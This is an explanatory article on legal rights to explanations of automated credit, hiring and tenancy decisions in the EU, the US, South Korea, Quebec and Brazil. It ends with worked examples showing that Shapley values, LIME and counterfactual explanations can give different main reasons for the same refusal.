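Under any other reading, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it had made no decision, while the bank, which had made the decision, generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU treated this gap as a way around Article 22.

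The ruling also affects whether agencies may produce such scores. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, so an agency whose scores count as decisions must qualify for one of the three exceptions. The German court doubted that its national law provided one, because the statute regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

The judgment does not define how much reliance counts as "strong". A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 people with low scores clearly relies strongly on the scores, but the answer is unclear for a bank that refuses 60.

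### The right the court recognised in 2025

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how little an organisation might offer as an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

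An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate. The agency provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

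The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The organisation must describe concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complicated.

The ruling settled the main point of the dispute against Wachter and her colleagues. The court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it did not matter that the recital creates no rights by itself. It also reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. But it did not give them a right to the algorithm, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough of an explanation, because most people could not understand either.

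It is less clear how closely an explanation must follow the individual case. According to the English text of the judgment, the explanation must allow people to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The judgment also says that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result.

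### An explanation that fails and one that passes

Suppose that a scoring company estimates how likely customers are to pay all their bills on time, and a phone company automatically refuses anyone below 80%. This invented explanation would fail:

> We calculated your score as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.2 − 0.9u + 0.1a. Your score was 0.43 and the required score is 0.80.

Everything in it is correct, but few customers could use it, and it doesn't even state what u and a stand for. An explanation of the same decision that would probably pass might read:

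> Our software estimated a 43% chance that you would pay all your bills on time. The phone company automatically refuses anyone below 80%. We based the estimate on your two unpaid bills in the past three years, which we found in a debt register, and your three years at your present address. The unpaid bills led to the refusal. With none, your estimate would have been 82% and the company would have accepted you. With one, it would have been 65%, which is still too low. Ten years at your address would not have made up for two unpaid bills. If our record of the bills is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to reconsider it.

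The customer can now check the two bills and knows which correction would change the result. Real scoring models may use hundreds of facts that affect one another, and whether technical methods can explain these models accurately is a separate question.

Łukasz Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification, because even a clear account of the calculation is not enough. He gives the example of a borrower who learns that they would have got the loan if they had been 50 or younger. That explains the refusal but does not justify it, and the borrower cannot become younger.

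That would be more useful to people who suspect discrimination, but it goes further than the judgment, which requires the organisation to describe what it did but not to defend it. The borrower in this example is still better off than before, because the explanation shows that age decided the outcome and they can use it as evidence in a discrimination claim.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further information. Austrian law supported this claim by generally denying access to personal data where access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the scores that the Vienna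 expert wanted for comparison.

The specimen explanation shows why companies worry about this. A competitor who knows the type of formula could work out from the percentages how much weight an unpaid bill carries. The company could reduce that risk by leaving out the percentages and stating only which changes would have led to acceptance.

This procedure stops a company from being the sole judge of its own secrecy claim. But the person may have to trust an authority's assessment of evidence they have not seen, and the authority needs enough technical skill to notice a false explanation. The procedure can also be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in Austria.

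### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right depends on a decision being based "solely" on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act instead covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply when a recruiter chooses from a list that software has ranked.

Anyone subject to such a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The person must also consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, a judgement the wording leaves to them.

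The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems with a high-risk use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or policing. It excludes one listed use, critical infrastructure such as electricity networks. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 does not cover a simple points table that a clerk adds up, because the table is not an AI system, although the GDPR can apply to both simple and complex software.

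Police in London stopped Shaun Thompson after a false face recognition alert. Someone stopped this way in the EU could in principle use Article 86 to learn that an alert had led to the stop. An EU country could remove that possibility by passing an exception for police work.

Article 86 may also reopen the gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed. The right applies against a deployer that makes the decision. If a phone company buys scores from a credit agency, the agency uses the AI system but the phone company decides, so each could argue that the other owes the explanation. The CJEU could extend its reasoning in SCHUFA to prevent this, but it has not yet had to decide the question.

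### Does Article 86 already apply?

European law seems to give a right to an explanation, under Article 86 of the AI Act. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's timetable as amended in 2026. The Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception delays the high-risk duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2027. None of them mentions Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also treats 2 August as the starting date for all remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone.

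A deployer could object that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. On that argument, no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and nobody can use the right yet.

The wording favours the person asking for an explanation. Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to Annex III, and the drafters, who exempted a single paragraph, Article 6(5), from the postponement, could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The amendment's purpose supports the same reading. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up assessment bodies as reasons for changing the Act, and a deployer can explain a decision without either. Still, the objection is plausible enough for a deployer to refuse a request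 until a court decides.

A deployer willing to explain a decision may also lack the information to do so. From December 2027, the Act will require developers to give deployers the means to interpret a system's output. Until then, an employer asked for an explanation may know only that the software ranked an applicant 212th.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a more specific right to an explanation. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The consumer also has the right to express their view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rules apply from 20 November 2026 through each member state's national law.

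| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the person asks | The organisation that made the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
| What they must receive | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
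| Decisions with real human involvement | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 August 2026, on the literal reading | 20 November 2026 |

Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides a right to an explanation. That is probably true of ordinary consumer loans, but the directive does not cover mortgages or a phone contract like CK's. The AI Act could still be useful in those cases when an employee makes the final decision.

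Borrowers can still need the GDPR as well as the directive. A lender can explain how much weight it gave a credit agency's score, but it may not know how the agency calculated that score. In a case like OQ's, the borrower may have to ask the lender under the directive and the agency under the GDPR.

The directive also limits the lender's assessment to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Borrowers can judge the explanation against this standard. If it shows that the score depended on a borrower's friends on social media, the borrower can object that the lender should not have used that information.

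### Decisions with a token human

Critics of Article 22 say that an organisation can easily avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. For example, a benefits official may follow a fraud warning because they could be blamed for overruling it if the claim later proved false, and could blame the software if the warning was wrong.

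European data protection authorities stated in guidelines they revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the person who reviews the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. The guidelines are not binding, but the CJEU relied on other parts of them in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a rejected applicant cannot see what the employee did. The organisation's records would help. If an employee approved 1,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, each took 29 seconds on average, too little time to examine the evidence. A record of how often employees disagree with the software is also useful, though a low figure could mean that they never check its recommendations or that the software is usually right.

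In SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as the decision itself when someone else relies heavily on it, so a bank employee's signature makes no difference to the credit agency's duties. But that case involved a score that passed from one company to another. The same reasoning may not apply when a benefits agency calculates a score itself and one of its own officials signs the decision. The agency then has all the information, so the gap in protection that worried the court is smaller, but the person affected still needs an explanation.

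The wording of Article 15 may allow a wider right. The Article requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, which suggests that the information could be due in other cases too. The CJEU has not ruled on whether it is ever due outside Article 22.

The criticism is therefore right about the GDPR, but it matters less now that Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive cover decisions in which people take part. It still applies to uses that neither law covers. For example, a private landlord who rejects a tenant after looking at a software score may owe no explanation if the landlord made a genuine decision, and the tenant will find it hard to prove that the landlord did not.

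### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission wants to reduce the cost of complying with EU law and says the package will save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Commission's proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. A company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would make fully automated lending easier to justify, though lenders would still have to provide the safeguards. Another proposed change would let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. If a court applied that broadly, an employer might refuse to explain a rejection to someone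 preparing a discrimination claim.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, which determines whether people have a right of access. Until the negotiators agree and both institutions approve the result, Article 22 keeps its original wording. The Commission's version would also keep the word "solely", so it would not extend the GDPR right to decisions in which a person plays a real part.

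## What reasons must be given in the United States and elsewhere?

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, four decades before the GDPR. No general federal law requires landlords or employers to do the same. States have begun to fill that gap, and new rules in Colorado and California start on 1 January 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. In 1976, Congress added a requirement that lenders give reasons, which makes it harder for them to discriminate.

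Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or explain how to request them. It must state the specific, principal reasons, so it cannot just say that the applicant did not reach its qualifying score or cite its internal policies. But it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

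The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires anyone who turns a person down because of a consumer report to notify that person. A consumer report is a file compiled by a credit bureau, tenant-screening firm or background checker. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency did not make the decision, and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors. If a credit score played a part, the notice must also give the score and the main factors that lowered it.

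Landlords and employers have to send FCRA notices too, but they do not have to give reasons for their decisions. Erin Kistler's lawsuit against Eightfold AI depends on whether a hiring score counts as a consumer report.

### How a lender finds the reasons

Older credit scores come from a points table, so a lender can find its reasons for turning down an applicant by subtraction. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either those who only just passed or all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant scored 165.

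| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 105 | 45 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Time in present job | 35 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 50 | 45 | None | 50 | None |
| Total | 165 | 205 | | 255 | |

The first method identifies using too much of the credit limit as the main reason for the refusal, while the second identifies payment history. Both answers are lawful. The first is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to be approved next time, because it shows what separates them from people who were barely approved.

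A machine-learning model has no such table, since the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Lenders commonly use feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs, and report the inputs that lowered the score most. Here too, the result depends on the choice of comparison group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In May 2022, it said that a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023, it warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be the wrong reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they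 shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

Circulars explain how the bureau interprets the law. They do not bind the courts, and the bureau can withdraw one far more easily than it can change a regulation. But the duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complicated models, so a lender would take a considerable risk by assuming that the duty ends when a circular is withdrawn.

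### The Colorado act that never took effect

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions, which it has since repealed and replaced. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists this among the repealed duties, along with risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed disclosures to consumers. Companies would also have had to report known or foreseeable risks of discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*.

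The Colorado General Assembly postponed the act and then replaced it before any of these duties began. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It relies on telling people about decisions after they are made, and leaves discrimination to the state's existing laws.

The 2024 act would also have entitled a refused person to the principal reasons for the decision. The new act instead requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it, which need not include a reason. "We refused your application, and an automated score was one of the factors we considered" would arguably satisfy this requirement.

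### Which tools the new act covers

The act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It does not cover policing, so it would not help someone stopped because of a false face recognition alert. Even within the listed areas, most health-care providers follow separate rules, and the act excludes fraud-prevention technology, which may include the kind of model that benefits agencies use to choose claims for investigation.

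Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending people. Clerical uses do not count. This threshold is much lower than the one in New York City's hiring law. An employer who gives a score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% needs no audit in New York City but has to notify rejected applicants in Colorado.

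An employer could still claim that its recruiters ignored the score, and a rejected applicant could hardly prove otherwise. The attorney general's rules address this by reversing the burden of proof. If the software scores, ranks or recommends a person and the deployer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters (Staney, 2026), reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, though formal steps remained in early December.

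The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding had the time, expertise and authority to make an independent assessment, and examined substantial information other than the score. It can also point to a decision that went against the software. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the deployer can probably rebut it if there is a record of the review. It cannot rebut the presumption if the manager just hires the first name on a ranked list.

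The attorney general's office had proposed two versions of this test in August. It chose the second, which Byte Back (2026) judged easier for deployers to satisfy.

### What a refused person can ask for

Before using a covered tool, the deployer must give notice that it does so. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link next to an online application form. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to send them

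- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role,
- a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, and
- an explanation of their rights to correct data and seek human review.

Staney reports that the adopted rules give the deployer 15 days to answer a request for more information. The deployer must acknowledge a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

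People can have factual errors corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A tenant can therefore challenge a false record of unpaid rent, but the score calculated from it stands unless the landlord agrees or is required to reconsider.

Under the act, a human reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's answer. The adopted rules also forbid using AI in the review. However, a deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed judging this by the harm to the person, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the business, among other factors. The deployer would have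 had to prove that a review was unreasonable. No one has yet carried out a review under this act, so it is not known how often these reviews change a wrong decision.

Under Colorado's act, a deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is withholding something. Unlike EU law, the act does not require the deployer to submit its trade secret claim to a court or regulator, so the deployer in effect judges the claim alone unless the attorney general investigates.

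Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A borrower can sue a lender for breaking ECOA, but the Colorado act gives a refused person no new right to sue. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. That is not enough time to check many refusals, so enforcement will depend heavily on complaints.

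### California's narrower rules

California's privacy regulator issued the state's rules, which apply to businesses that meet any one of three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and also covers non-profit organisations.

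The bigger difference is that California covers only technology that "substantially replaces" human decisions. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. Similar evidence rebuts Colorado's presumption that the software mattered, but California's rules contain no such presumption, and they leave out insurance and government benefits.

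People covered by California's rules get more than people in Colorado. The business must tell them in advance what kinds of information affect the result, how it uses the result and what part a human plays. It must either let them opt out in favour of another process or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that assess only a person's ability to perform, without unlawful discrimination. After the decision, people can ask how the software processed their information, what it produced and how the business used that output.

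Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act applies to data sets that California exempts. For example, California's privacy law largely exempts consumer reports that the FCRA already regulates, and many landlords rely on these reports.

### One refused tenant

Suppose a tenant applies to rent a flat from a large letting company. The company's screening software reads a background report and gives the tenant 48 points out of 100, below the pass mark of 60. The low score comes mainly from an eviction case against somebody else with the same name. A letting agent sees the score and refuses the application.

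| Law | What the tenant would learn |
|---|---|
| ECOA | Nothing, because a lease is not normally credit |
| FCRA | Which agency supplied the background report, and how to get a copy and dispute it |
| Colorado's act | The role of the score; on request, the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data; how to correct errors and seek human review |
| Colorado's August draft rules | In addition, the score of 48, the principal reason for the refusal and the data behind it |
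| California, if the agent reviewed the whole application | Nothing |
| California, if the agent only checked the score | On request, how the software processed the tenant's data, the score and its use, unless the exemption for consumer reports applies |

The FCRA notice helps the tenant order the report, find the eviction case and have the agency remove it. But the notice does not show that this case caused the refusal, so a tenant with a long report may dispute the wrong entry. The Colorado notice discloses the software's part in the decision and gives the tenant a way to ask the landlord to reconsider, which the FCRA does not provide.

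The more specific these notices are, the more they help. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If the applicant instead learned that the employer had counted four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, they could check the record or argue that the employer had left out a relevant job. Our tenant would need to read "an eviction case from 2021", since "rental history" could refer to many things. The August draft would have banned vague references to company policy, but it accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough.

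The deadlines also disadvantage the tenant. If the company refuses the application on 1 February, its notice is due by 3 March. A tenant who asks for a human review that day may wait until 17 April for the answer, and by then somebody else will probably be living in the flat. The August draft would have suspended the adverse outcome during a review "where possible", which is easier when a tenant is about to lose a home than when an applicant has not yet moved in. It also presumed that a review was commercially reasonable where the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, but losing one flat among many might not qualify.

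### Objections on cost and timing

Colorado's rules were due to take effect about six weeks after their adoption. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups objected to the timetable and to possible conflicts with existing laws. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this statement was not binding.

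Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no figures for the cost of compliance. That is a fair criticism, but the comments give no estimate either, so the cost objection is hard to assess. The notices are probably cheap. Lenders have sent similar ones for half a century, and software that can score 10,000 applicants can also generate notices for those rejected. The cost of human review, however, rises with every request. If an employer rejects 10,000 people, 2% of them ask for a review and each review takes 45 minutes, the reviews take 150 hours. This is a real expense for a small firm, though the words "commercially reasonable" already allow for it.

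The October draft required deployers to name the sources of their data, including data brokers, courts and social media companies. Crenshaw called this unworkable for businesses with long chains of suppliers and proposed naming only categories, such as "public records". It may indeed be impossible to trace every upstream source, but "public records" would not tell our tenant which court or database had the false eviction case. Crenshaw's fallback proposal, to name whoever supplied the data directly, would at least tell the tenant whom to ask first.

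The Chamber also opposed disclosing scores, which it said could help competitors or fraudsters reconstruct a model. But a single score reveals very little about the model, and lenders already disclose credit scores under the FCRA. The risk is greater when someone can submit many applications and collect the scores, as with benefit claims.

Crenshaw's best point is that the law presumes a recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the software was following it, even if the recruiter reached that conclusion independently. Crenshaw is right that this presumption does not distinguish a careful recruiter with an accurate tool from one who simply approves the tool's output. But only the employer has the records that could distinguish them, and the presumption determines only whether the duties apply, not whether anyone discriminated. An employer that would rather not contest the presumption can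 send the notice.

Consumer groups, by contrast, objected that deployers could use some provisions of the draft rules to evade their duties. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay made this objection in joint comments filed on 26 October, the day of the public hearing, though they welcomed the draft as a step forward. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified that many of the rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal evidence may be one reason for concern, because an employer writes its own record of the review and no applicant will see it unless the attorney general asks for it.

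### The xAI lawsuit and federal pre-emption

Colorado's duties may take effect some time before anyone can enforce them. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act, and enforcement has been suspended since, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The legislature has since repealed the 2024 act, but Mills and Staney both treat the suspension as covering its replacement. The start date has not moved, so a company that ignores the new act in January will be breaking the law, although the attorney general cannot yet enforce it.

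The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption, but the president cannot do so by order alone. In June, GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, listed three sources of pressure: an executive order of December 2025, a Justice Department task force for challenging state AI laws in court, and a White House proposal of March 2026 for legislation. None had overridden a state law by then. In late November and early December, Zweifel-Keegan and Staney still expected the Colorado and California rules to start on time.

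If Congress pre-empted these laws, ECOA and the FCRA would still apply because they are federal. Refused borrowers would still get reasons, but our tenant would get only the name of the agency that supplied the background report.

### South Korea, Quebec and Brazil

Since March 2024, an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act has given South Koreans a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. They can sometimes refuse such a decision, but not if they consented to the automation or if a law or contract provides for it. In those cases they can still ask for an explanation. Organisations must also publish the criteria and procedures they use.

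South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" systems, including those used in hiring and loan decisions. People affected should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Operators can therefore cite a model's complexity as an excuse for not fully explaining a result, which American lenders cannot do.

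Quebec requires more detail. Since September 2023, a business that makes a decision entirely by automated means has had to tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the result. The person can correct the information and put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Public bodies have equivalent duties. Unlike the laws in Europe and South Korea, Quebec's law is not limited to significant decisions, so it covers even a refused discount. It does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, which would exclude our tenant if the letting agent had considered the whole application.

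In Brazil, the General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, including credit scores. They can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures used. Legislators wanted a human to carry out the review, but the president vetoed that requirement in 2019, so the review may also be automated. If a company withholds information as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

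## Can a complex model be explained accurately?

A deployer can meet a duty to give reasons only if it can find out why its software produced a result. With a complex model, developers have to infer the reasons by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes.

They mostly use Shapley values, local surrogate models or counterfactual explanations. If the model is small enough, anyone can work out all three by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants for risk as follows:

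- everyone starts with 20 points,
- each payment missed in the past two years adds 5,
- using more than half of the credit limit adds 4,
- a credit history shorter than three years adds 2, and
- high credit use and a short history together add a further 18.

The lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more. One applicant has missed three payments, uses 90% of their limit and has a one-year history. Their score is 20 + 15 + 4 + 2 + 18 = 59, so the lender refuses the loan.

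### Shapley values

A Shapley value is one input's share of the difference between two scores. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here it compares the applicant with a baseline, an approved customer who has no missed payments, 30% of the limit in use and a ten-year history, and who scores 20. It then divides the 39-point difference between their scores among the three inputs.

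The lender first scores every mixture of the two people.

| Inputs taken from the refused applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Missed payments | 35 |
| Credit use | 24 |
| History | 22 |
| Missed payments and credit use | 39 |
| Missed payments and history | 37 |
| Credit use and history | 44 |
| All three | 59 |

The method starts from the approved customer and switches one input at a time to the refused applicant's value. Switching credit use adds 4 points if the history is still long, but 22 if it is already short. Because the order matters, the method averages each input's effect over all six orders.

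| Order of switching | Missed payments | Credit use | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, use, history | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| Payments, history, use | 15 | 22 | 2 |
| Use, payments, history | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| Use, history, payments | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| History, payments, use | 15 | 22 | 2 |
| History, use, payments | 15 | 22 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 13 | 11 |

The general formula for input i is

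φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S come from the refused applicant. For credit use this gives ⅓ × 4 + ⅙ × 4 + ⅙ × 22 + ⅓ × 22 = 13, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a version of Shapley values for machine learning. They proved that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three useful properties. The numbers add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

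The number of mixtures doubles with each added input, so a model with 17 inputs has 131,072. Programs for large models therefore usually estimate the values from a sample.

### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The simple model is the surrogate. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

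Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered version of the application, f(z) is the real model's score for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

Take the same eight mixtures and halve the weight for each input that differs from the refused applicant's. With only three inputs there is no need for the penalty. The best-fitting surrogate is then

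12 + 15 (missed payments) + 16 (credit use) + 14 (history)

where each bracket is 1 for the refused applicant's value and 0 for the approved customer's. Credit use is now the main reason, although the eight scores are the same as before. The surrogate predicts 57 for the applicant and not 59, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce the 18 points that two inputs add together.

Whoever runs LIME chooses the weights. If all eight mixtures counted equally, the surrogate would give 15, 13 and 11, and missed payments would rank first again. LIME also normally tests a random sample of variations, so two runs can give different results.

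### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats finding one as a search for the altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, y′ is the outcome the applicant wants and d is the distance between the two applications. Raising λ makes missing that outcome ever more costly, so the search settles on the nearest application that succeeds. The paper suggests adding up the changes after dividing each by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much customers typically differ on it.

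For our loan, wiping out all three missed payments would leave 44 points, which is still a refusal. Cutting credit use to 50% would bring the score down to 37, and a three-year history would bring it down to 39. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20 percentage points for credit use and four years for history. The distances are

credit use: 40 ÷ 20 = 2

history: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

The nearest counterfactual is therefore "with a three-year credit history, we would have approved the loan". If most of the lender's customers were young and their histories typically differed by only five months, the distance to a three-year history would be almost 5, so the lender would mention credit use instead.

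Both statements are true, and a model with many inputs can have a very large number of others that are also true. The nearest counterfactual is not always the most useful, because the applicant can pay down a card this month but can only wait for a longer history. The paper recommends giving people several counterfactuals.

A counterfactual also holds everything else constant, but in reality other factors change too. If this applicant waits two years without missing another payment, the old missed payments will also drop out of the score.

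### Three methods, three main reasons

Shapley values attribute the decision to the missed payments, LIME to credit use, and the nearest counterfactual to the short history. All three calculations are correct, but the results differ because each method addresses a different question about how the same five rules apply to the same person.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either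 used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Newer work has found the same problem in credit models. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on about 26,000 loan applications and explained it with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but two random lists would share about six because the model had only 17 inputs. The methods also agreed only weakly on the order of inputs within the lists. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest inputs ranked consistently, but the ranks of those in the middle varied. A lender that has to list several reasons may well include some of these less stable inputs.

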